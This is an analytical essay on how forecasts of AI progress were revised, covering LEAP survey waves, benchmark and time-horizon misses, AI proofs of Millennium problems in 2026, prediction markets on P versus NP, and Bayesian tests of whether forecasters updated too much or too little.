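Some panelists gave low forecasts for FrontierMath because they thought the fastest progress was over. Others pointed to a shortage of mathematical writing that shows how experts reason, or doubted that AI companies cared enough about mathematics to work on it. The public's median forecast was even further off, at 50% for 2030.

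Todd was more bullish than most panelists but underestimated several results. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will underestimate progress while scores are low. Todd corrected this mistake by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Experts' error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was large in percentage terms but rests on very few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts expected AI to score 33% by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached this score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The top four earlier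 models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The forecast of 14% for 2026 meant solving about two. Each problem is worth almost seven points, and the set of problems changes over time. Experts clearly underestimated progress, but the benchmark is too small to show precisely by how much.

### Mythos and the time horizon

The 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave began. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had chosen not to release widely. This passed the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. A few panelists may have answered after seeing the result, which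 would have raised the medians slightly.

These forecasts were low even without Mythos. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between 20 April and the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every 216 days. That is close to the long-run doubling time of 210 days for METR's 50% horizon, but Greenblatt had already found a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. At that faster pace, the 80% horizon would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast six hours and in October thought this was on track.

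Experts expected an even sharper slowdown after 2026. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. At the pace they forecast for 2026, going from 3.4 to 8 hours would take about nine months, but their median forecasts for the two milestones are three to four years apart. The medians may come from different people, so it is possible that no single expert held both views. Superforecasters gave 2028, which fits the trend better, and the public gave 2037.

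### Better forecasts about the economy

Todd found that forecasters had done better on the wider economy. Most had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there was none. This was fairly easy to predict, because a forecaster who ignored AI would probably have said the same. AI companies' revenue was harder to predict. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

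The panelists also appear to have underestimated AI use at work, possibly because their starting figure was too low. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Their starting figure for late 2024 was 2%, which the researchers who produced it later revised to a range centered on 4.1%. The panelists therefore expected use to double, but it grew by about 40% on the revised figures. If the old and new figures are comparable, the panelists overestimated growth.

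These results help explain why large errors about benchmarks led to such small changes on the impact scale. A panelist can be badly wrong about FrontierMath and still reasonably believe that companies will take decades to reorganize around AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey, found that experts disagreed about economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

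Experts in a later LEAP wave expected modest effects even from rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in this scenario the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently. Someone with these views would need to see changes in the economy, rather than another benchmark result, before revising their forecast much on the impact scale.

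### What the 23% measured

The institute also corrected how it presented one of its most quoted results. The first wave described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into weeks. The original report said the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match, but the survey had asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

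In December 2025 the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two are different. Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

On the same assumptions, a forecaster who predicts a share of 23% gives rapid progress a chance of only about 4%. But many of the experts probably misread the question and entered their own probability, so we can't conclude that they meant 4%. A superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder at the end of what people were forecasting.

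The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post announcing the results, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about panelists' choices on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be scored. It also argued that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal accepted this but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question that can be scored.

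Another critic on the forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, but Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Calling this "slow" may have led panelists to expect more progress.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* made a related complaint in 2026, that the institute's short summary of the fifth wave gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it supplies the superforecasters and that part of the survey was about when AI will forecast better than they do.

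### Questions the panel could answer again

In the eighth wave, panelists also answered a clearer question about general AI. They gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it happens.

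The 2050 date assumes that the panel eventually agrees, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. They also put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, which implies an overall median of around 2057. That date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers. The experts had not answered this question before, so their answers set a baseline but don't show a revision.

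The ninth and tenth waves, which ran from 19 May to 7 July 2026, covered AI's risks and benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries report no repeated questions. Mythos did influence some answers about regulation. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists who thought a government would soon restrict an AI release saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for that.

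The comparison between the first and eighth waves therefore ends before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic. In 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance of an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues had planned to ask that question again.

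## Mathematics, from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. DeepMind's model scored 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In the 2022 tournament that ended just before ChatGPT's release, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

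Metaculus forecasters had less reason than the superforecasters to be surprised. In mid-2022, after Minerva, their median forecast put an Olympiad gold about seven years away. Assuming the same chance each year, that implied a 26% probability by July 2025, about eleven times the superforecasters' figure.

### From contest problems to research

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the medals did not show how soon AI would solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. The usual benchmark is the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025.

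The medals did not bring forward the median Metaculus date for an AI solving a Millennium problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI working on its own will settle one of these problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median moved from December 2033 in January 2025 to June 2035 in November 2025, so the expected wait grew from 8.9 years to 9.6. But the question had only 14 forecasters in January and 20 in November. If the six newcomers made the six most recent forecasts, they would have carried about 60% of the weight, so the original forecasters could have moved earlier without visibly changing the median.

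LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to its panel about a month after the medals, asking for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the Olympiad results, while those with low forecasts tended to see research as a different kind of challenge. One mathematician pointed out that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. LEAP had not asked the question before July, so its results show how panelists interpreted the medals but not whether the medals changed their forecasts.

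The number theorist Daniel Litt publicly changed his mind. In 2025 he bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and by August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

### What each forecast was about

Forecasts for a famous open problem differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. The most pessimistic comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. The table uses Todd's paraphrase of the survey question.

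| Forecast made | Who answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | AI solves an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 |
| August–September 2025 | 277 experts (LEAP) | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| November 2025 | 20 Metaculus users | AI settles a Millennium problem independently, with journal publication | June 2035 |
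| November 2025 | 61 Metaculus users | anyone solves the next Millennium problem | September 2031 |

A straight line between LEAP's last two figures reaches 50% around 2038, about 16 years before the AI Impacts date. The Olympiad medals came between the two surveys, but LEAP also counted substantial assistance and recruited different people, so the gap doesn't measure a reaction to the medals.

In September 2026, an AI from OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations for moving fluids. LEAP's experts had given this kind of result a 10% chance by 2027, and Todd had given it 7% by December 2027. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

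Some of the low forecasts partly reflected how slowly mathematicians accept proofs. Many LEAP panelists noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. The question's wording did not clearly require a prize, but a panelist who thought it did could have expected rapid progress and still given a low forecast.

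The same difficulty affects questions about the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer-checked proof does not meet the prize rules until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it. A small play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, at one point put the chance of no proof at 86%, but it counted only proofs published in a prestigious journal. A question with such terms can stay open for years after the event most people think it is about.

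### The Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a particular function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

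The median Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. An earlier median of April 2044 appears beside casens (2021), in *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, in a copy of the page from about July 2025. The median may therefore have changed little in the year after the Olympiad medals. If it was still 2044 in July 2026, the implied yearly chance of a proof doubled from about 4% to 8% over the next four months.

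Much of that change may have followed 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and the new result reduced this to 3/8. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) considered that enough for most of the consequences a full proof would have in number theory. When asked at dinner on 19 November whether an AI proof of the full hypothesis was still several years away, he cited this result as a reason not to be sure.

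The two Metaculus readings are from July and mid-November, and other relevant results appeared between them, so it is unknown how much of the move came after 6 October. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described significant progress by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. A Caltech list (2026) includes another result from that month, on a problem open for 27 years, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. The October release is the strongest candidate for a single cause because it included a direct advance on the hypothesis, but most of the nine-year move could have happened before then.

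The release was a sign of what AI could do, and it also made a proof more likely. Alpöge's timeline of the discovery runs from a technique that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. Forecasters therefore had reason to change their forecasts because new tools were available, even if their view of the models' capabilities stayed the same.

### How stale forecasts exaggerate the miss

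The published median of 2035 probably makes active forecasters look less accurate than they were. Mowshowitz allowed for stale forecasts by assuming the real median was somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

Metaculus's weighting formula shows how large the effect could be. The copy from 2025 had 65 forecasters, with a quarter of the probability before June 2030 and half before April 2044. On a straight line between those dates, a third of it came before early 2035. Suppose that, after the October results, four of the 65 changed their forecasts to 2028 and nobody else returned to the question. The newest four forecasts carry 25% of the weight and the other 61 carry 75%. If each forecaster names a single date, the share of the weight before early 2035 is

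25% + 75% × 1/3 = 50%.

The published median would be early 2035 even though everyone who had looked at the question since October said 2028. A median in mid-2028 implies about a 35% chance of a proof each year, compared with 8% for the published median. Under the 2028 forecast, a proof in November 2026 would have been early but not very surprising.

Fresh forecasts were also low, so stale ones can't account for the whole miss. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. Prediction markets gave low odds too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth wave gave a 10% chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Spread evenly over the five problems that remained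 after Navier–Stokes, that is about 2% each, the same chance that a median of 2035 implies for a three-month period. On this comparison, the stale forecasts had not distorted the Metaculus date much.

Claude's own forecast was lower still. It gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When Claude later reviewed the mistake, it said its main error was failing to treat the question itself as evidence that someone might already have a proof. Outsiders made a similar but milder error from 16 to 20 November, when they were forecasting something that had already happened inside Anthropic.

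### P versus NP

After the proof, attention turned to another Millennium problem, P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money on future events, had a market on when someone would settle the question either way. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who noted that the price for a resolution before 2028 had risen from 5% to over 50% in a week.

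Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but also thought 5% had been too low. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) supports the second point. In October, models from OpenAI and then Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than the usual assumption that P and NP differ. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, responded that computer scientists should give "a little more weight" to the idea that P equals NP. All this was public while the market still stood at 5%.

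VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on 23 November, the same week as the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. This conjecture dates from 1979 and is an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, so its proof was more relevant to the market than a theorem about prime numbers. McKenzie commented after both proofs.

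McKenzie did not mention how much money had been traded. A few orders can move the price a long way in a thinly traded market, and Mowshowitz had not known this one existed until McKenzie's comment. A price from the week of the news also does not show that the revision lasted.

The prices for different dates are not very consistent. Traders gave a 16% chance to a resolution in the 37 days before 2027. If the price for 2028 was 50%, they gave about a 40% chance to one during 2027, assuming none came sooner. These prices imply a daily chance roughly three times as high in those 37 days as in 2027. Some traders may have suspected that a company already had an unannounced proof, as Anthropic did until 20 November. Without that suspicion, the pattern is hard to justify. Mowshowitz thought the 16% too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

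### What the proof should imply for P versus NP

Raising a forecast from 5% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence that strong depends on how closely the two problems are connected.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a "sweep", in which AI settles most famous problems within a couple of years. P versus NP has a 20% chance of falling before 2028 if there is a sweep and a 1.25% chance if there isn't, which gives 5% overall. The forecaster also thinks a Riemann proof by late November has a 10% chance if there is a sweep and a 1% chance otherwise. These inputs are invented, but they put the overall chance of the proof at 2.8%, close to what superforecasters seem to have believed. After the proof, the probability of a sweep is

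0.2 × 0.10 / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 71%,

and the forecast for P versus NP is

0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 1.25% ≈ 15%.

The forecast triples but stays far below 50%. Even certainty about a sweep could not raise it above 20%, because P versus NP might be too hard regardless. There is some reason to think so, since Alpöge and Claude had a model to follow. Alpöge says his argument descends from one that had already settled a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis.

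A trader who thinks a sweep would give P versus NP a 60% chance has no such ceiling. But if that trader's earlier forecast was 5%, they must have given a sweep only about an 8% chance, and moving to 50% now requires a likelihood ratio of 55. They would have to believe, for example, that a Riemann proof had a 20% chance if a sweep was under way and less than 0.4% if it wasn't. The second figure is hard to justify after October, when the quasi-Riemann result was already public.

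The VP and VNP proofs close part of the gap. If they were three times as probable given that P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as given that it is not, they raise the forecast from 15% to about a third. Together the two pieces of news multiply the original odds by nearly ten. The same factor would raise a starting price of 10% to 52%. On these numbers, traders who began at 5% overreacted to the news, but the price they reached would have been about right if the market had started at 10%.

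### Do the methods generalize?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, argues that we can learn a great deal about general AI from the proof. His first argument is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This answers a reasonable objection to earlier results, that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Some such warnings are on record. In 2024 the number theorist Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American, in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, that he would not want to meet an AI capable of proving the hypothesis. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), written two months before the proof, describes solving Millennium problems in general as a sign that even skeptical computer scientists would have accepted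 twenty years ago.

Yudkowsky's second step is that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but comes from a process that may reach weapons grade. Häggström, a mathematician, reasons similarly. He points out that software engineering and cybersecurity advanced rapidly over the same twelve months, and that both share a lot with AI research.

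In the best opposing case, Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that proves the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. He grants that such abstract work resembles the optimization needed to improve AI. Minerva is a modest precedent for his view, since its extra training helped far more on competition problems than on simpler word problems.

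The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky needs the methods to carry over only to AI research, because better AI could then learn the rest. The main question is how much of AI research has a definite test. A program can check in minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may take months and a lot of computing power to establish the value of a research direction. METR's finding that AI had probably sped up Anthropic's research supports Yudkowsky on this point, but METR published it two weeks before the proof, so a forecaster who had already taken it into account should not count it again.

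Another objection is that the hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Häggström reports this suggestion but considers it mostly an excuse. He quotes Nate Soares, who warns about advanced AI. Soares conceded the point but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected. Some evidence does support the objection. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft proof of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. By his own account, it has several problems and is far from ready. If it can be repaired, one person came close to the same result at about the same time, and the AI proof would be weaker evidence of superhuman ability.

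Alpöge's part in the work also weakens the evidence about what AI can do alone. He chose the simplified setting in which the key ideas first appeared and guided Claude to the right analogy. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Forecasts of general AI after 20 November

Given these arguments, the likelihood ratio for general AI is probably modest. A forecaster who agrees with the Metaculus median of April 2030 on the strong question, about 3.4 years away, could give a 38% probability to a world where general AI has a 40% chance of arriving each year, and 62% to one where it has a 10% chance. If the proof was twice as probable in the faster world, the 38% becomes 55% and the median is 2.5 years away. If the ratio is only 1.3, because mathematics carries over poorly to other work, the median is about 3.0 years away. The proof therefore brings the forecast forward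 by between five and eleven months. Someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky's argument would use a higher ratio and move further, while someone who thinks mathematical ability is separate from other abilities should hardly move.

Very few AGI forecasts were recorded both before and after the Riemann proof. The clearest case is Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had kept the same forecast for nearly two decades. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November he changed it to an earlier date. That was five days after the Riemann proof and two days after the VP and VNP proofs, so the timing alone doesn't show which of them, if either, persuaded him. The Metaculus forecast of April 2030 dates from November or soon after and could have been taken before or after the announcement. The AI Futures Project published its medians of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher on 10 November, before the Riemann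 proof, so they provide a baseline but don't show a reaction.

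## Were the revisions the right size, and did they last

The table compares eleven revisions from 2016 to 2026. Most followed an impressive result, but one came during 2025, when forecasters saw no sudden jump in progress.

| Case | Before | After | Time between | Same people? | What happened to the revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Fan Hui: AI to beat a Go professional in 2016 (Metaculus) | 30% | 90% | weeks | partly | question closed soon after | it happened |
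| GPT-3: weak AGI (Metaculus) | about 2050 | 2032 | about 7 months | few | back to 2047 after 14 months | unknown |
| Minerva: MATH score in June 2023 (Hypermind) | 21% | 64.1% | 11 months | unclear | question resolved a year later | 69.6% |
| PaLM to Gato: weak AGI (Metaculus) | about 2042 | January 2027 | about 2 months | partly | lost two years within weeks, then lasted | unknown |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4: strong AGI (Metaculus) | 2040 | October 2031 | 5 months | partly | lasted | unknown |
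| ChatGPT and GPT-4: HLMI (AI Impacts) | 2060 | 2047 | 14 months | no | unclear | unknown |
| No jump in 2025: strong AGI (Metaculus) | April 2030 | June 2033 | about 9 months | unclear | back to April 2030 by late 2026 | unknown |
| Nine months of news: AI's impact by 2040, on a scale of 10 (LEAP experts) | 7.86 | 8.06 | 9 months | yes | not asked again yet | cannot be scored |
| OpenAI's October results: proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Metaculus) | 2040s | about 2035 | 4 months | unclear | overtaken by the proof | November 2026 |
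| METR's report: superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) | end of 2028 | 2027 | 3 months | yes | too recent | unknown |
| Riemann proof: P versus NP settled before 2028 (Kalshi) | 5% | over 50% | a week | unclear | too recent | unknown |

Forecasters moved toward faster progress in every case except 2025. Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift toward earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power. But people using all three methods were watching the same few releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The choice of cases also favors revisions toward faster progress, because observers call a result a landmark only when it exceeds their expectations.

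Only three cases have outcomes so far. The AlphaGo forecast of 90% looks fine, the MATH forecast was 5.5 points too low, and the date for the Riemann hypothesis was about nine years too late. The Riemann case isn't a fair test, because a forecast of when something will happen can be checked early only if the event comes early. The first ones checked therefore tend to be those that were too late. If AI had not settled the hypothesis until 2060, a forecast of 2035 would have been even further off, but nobody would know yet. The MATH question had a fixed deadline, which avoids this bias.

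The revisions also differ in how long they lasted. Forecasters reversed most of the 2020 move toward earlier dates within 14 months, and all of the 2025 move toward later dates within about 13 months. The much larger move of 2022 and early 2023 has lasted more than three years. Forecasters therefore don't only reverse revisions made out of excitement, and large revisions can last.

Few of these cases tracked the same people over time. Among those that did, LEAP's experts changed their forecasts little in nine months, while Kokotajlo changed his a lot in three. This difference may be due as much to the questions as to the people, since LEAP asked how AI would change society and Kokotajlo was forecasting the automation of AI research.

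### Correlated revisions

Economists can judge a series of revisions without waiting for the outcome. Nordhaus (*Forecasting Efficiency*, 1987) called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Only news can change such a forecast, and news is by definition unpredictable, so successive revisions should be uncorrelated.

Suppose a forecaster who raises a probability by four points in one month usually raises it by another two the next month. The extra two points were predictable, so the forecaster should have added all six at once. A positive correlation between successive revisions suggests that forecasters react too little, while a negative one, where falls tend to follow rises, suggests that they react too much. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 of 51 tests showed a positive correlation.

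As with the ten-sided die, a long run of moves in one direction does not break this rule if an occasional large move the other way cancels them on average.

The Metaculus AGI questions allow only a crude version of the test. Their median dates slip as time passes, so the yearly chance that each median implies is a better measure. On the weak question, this chance rose in 2020, fell by October 2021, and then rose at each of the next four readings (April 2022, October 2022, spring 2023 and the end of 2024). In three of the five pairs of successive revisions, both revisions went the same way. On the strong question, the chance rose three times between April 2022 and early 2025, fell during 2025 and rose again in 2026, so two of four pairs match. In total, five of nine pairs match, which is about what coin tosses would produce.

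Nine pairs are far too few to rule out either kind of error, and they are not independent because the two questions tend to move together. The result also depends heavily on which readings are used. Daily readings from April 2022 would show a long run in one direction, while skipping from early 2020 to 2023 would hide the reversal. The crowd also changes, and newcomers who arrive over several months can produce a steady drift even if each of them forecasts efficiently.

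Individual forecasters avoid that last problem. In April 2026 and again in August, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecast for the Automated Coder to an earlier date, and in November they did the same for a superhuman AI researcher. If revisions were equally likely to go either way, the second and third would both go in the same direction as the first a quarter of the time. The two men work together and use the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

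Once outcomes are known, Nordhaus's test also requires that earlier revisions not predict the final error. If forecasters who have just raised their forecasts still tend to be too low, they raised them too little. Benchmark forecasts do worse on this part of the test. Hypermind's crowd raised its MATH forecast by 43 points after Minerva and was still too low. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also raised theirs too little. Steinhardt was an exception, with a forecast slightly above the result.

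This is better evidence of underreaction than the AGI dates, but it is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests because all the questions were about how fast language models would improve over the same few years. A single surprise could have made every forecast too low, even if each forecaster had used the available information well.

### Movement and uncertainty

Another test compares how much a forecaster's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain.

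Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast's probability. Uncertainty is p(1−p), where p is the current probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Suppose a probability moves from p to q. Movement is (q−p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1−p) − q(1−q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

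(2p − 1)(p − q).

A Bayesian's upward and downward revisions cancel on average, so the average q equals p and this expression averages zero. The same is true at every later step.

Take again the forecaster who starts at 30% and moves to 46.2% if a demonstration appears and to 12.5% if it does not.

| What happens | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration appears | 52% | 0.026 | −0.039 |
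| No demonstration | 48% | 0.031 | 0.101 |
| Average | | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The averages match even though the individual rows don't. When the demonstration appears, the forecaster moves closer to 50% and becomes less certain. Someone who studied only the years with demonstrations would find movement without any fall in uncertainty, and might wrongly conclude that a perfect Bayesian had overreacted. A fair test also has to include the years without demonstrations.

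Now suppose that the forecaster rises from 30% to 46% after a demonstration and is back at 30% a year later. The movement is

0.16² + 0.16² = 0.051.

Uncertainty was 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it did not fall. A forecaster whose estimates routinely rose and then returned like this would be reacting to noise. But a single case proves little, because movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average. The forecaster may have had a good reason to raise the estimate and an equally good reason to lower it again, such as the failure of a promised successor to appear.

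Bounds in an earlier draft by Augenblick and Rabin imply that a single forecast path is weak evidence. For a Bayesian who starts at 30%, total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.5, and the forecaster would have to make the round trip 48 times to reach that level. The bounds are deliberately cautious. A test that pools many forecasts is much more sensitive, but Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3. The bounds can never be used to reject a single path for moving too little.

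With enough data, the test does find errors. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the sports-betting exchange Betfair passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

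### What the test can say about AI forecasts

The median dates for AGI, which make up most of the record, can't be used to test whether revisions were the right size. A 16-point change in a probability has a definite size because probabilities always lie between 0% and 100%, but an 18-year change in a median date is large for someone who was sure of the date to within five years and small for someone whose forecast stretched over centuries. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much it moves, could come from a Bayesian unless we also know the variance. Median dates have the same problem. A researcher with Metaculus's full daily curves could avoid it by calculating the probability of AGI before a fixed year and testing the changes in that probability.

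Three cases have usable probabilities. On the question about a Go professional, the forecast rose from 30% to 90%, then to certainty when AlphaGo won. Movement was 0.37, compared with initial uncertainty of 0.21. On the match with Lee Sedol, the forecast rose from 65% to 98%, then to certainty, with movement of 0.11 and initial uncertainty of 0.23. Across these two questions, movement totaled 0.48 and initial uncertainty 0.44, so movement was about 10% too high.

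Adding the market on P versus NP brings total movement to 0.68, against a net reduction in uncertainty of 0.24, so there was almost three times as much movement as expected. The market's rise from 5% to 50% added 0.20 to movement and increased uncertainty by 0.20. One unsettled market shouldn't change the result this much, and total movement is still far below the recommended 3. All three cases were also chosen because something dramatic happened, which biases the result toward too much movement.

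Forecasts on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, followed a very different path. According to the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields, the probability fluctuated until early 2022, then rose steeply and almost without interruption until June. It rose again after ChatGPT's release and was consistently above 95% by the fall of 2023.

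As a hypothetical example, if the forecast rose from 60% to 96% in twelve steps of three points, movement would be 12 × 0.03² = 0.011, while uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.04. The fall in uncertainty would be almost twenty times the movement, which would suggest that forecasters could have reached their conclusion much sooner.

Slow updating is a more natural explanation for a rise this smooth than Bayesian updating, though the arrival of new forecasters could have smoothed it too. A Bayesian could produce the same path. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so his chances rise slightly on each quiet day and drop to zero if he makes one. If the AI forecast worked like that, rising from 60% by three points a month unless some disaster sent it to zero, it would have a 60/96 = 62.5% chance of reaching 96% without a fall.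 But it is hard to think of any news in 2022 that could have ruled out human-level AI for the next 18 years.

### Too little, too much, or faster progress

This record has three possible explanations. Forecasters may react too little to evidence, so their forecasts keep moving in the same direction for years. They may overreact to vivid events and then move back toward their earlier forecasts. Or progress may have sped up, in which case even reasonable forecasts would have been too slow.

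Laboratory experiments suggest that people make both of the first two mistakes, depending on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) ran a version of a standard experiment in which people judge which of two initially equally likely possibilities is true, using a clue that is right with a known probability. If the clue is 60% reliable, the correct probability for the possibility it favors is 60%.

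Earlier experiments had mostly used reliable clues and found that people reacted too little. Augenblick and colleagues tested 500 people with clues at 16 levels of reliability, including very weak ones. Participants treated the weakest clues as if they were twice as strong as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a reliability of about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results. If it carried over to someone who starts at 30%, it would give the following revisions.

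| Actual likelihood ratio | Correct new probability | Predicted new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32.0% | 33.2% |
| 2 | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 89.6% | 76.5% |

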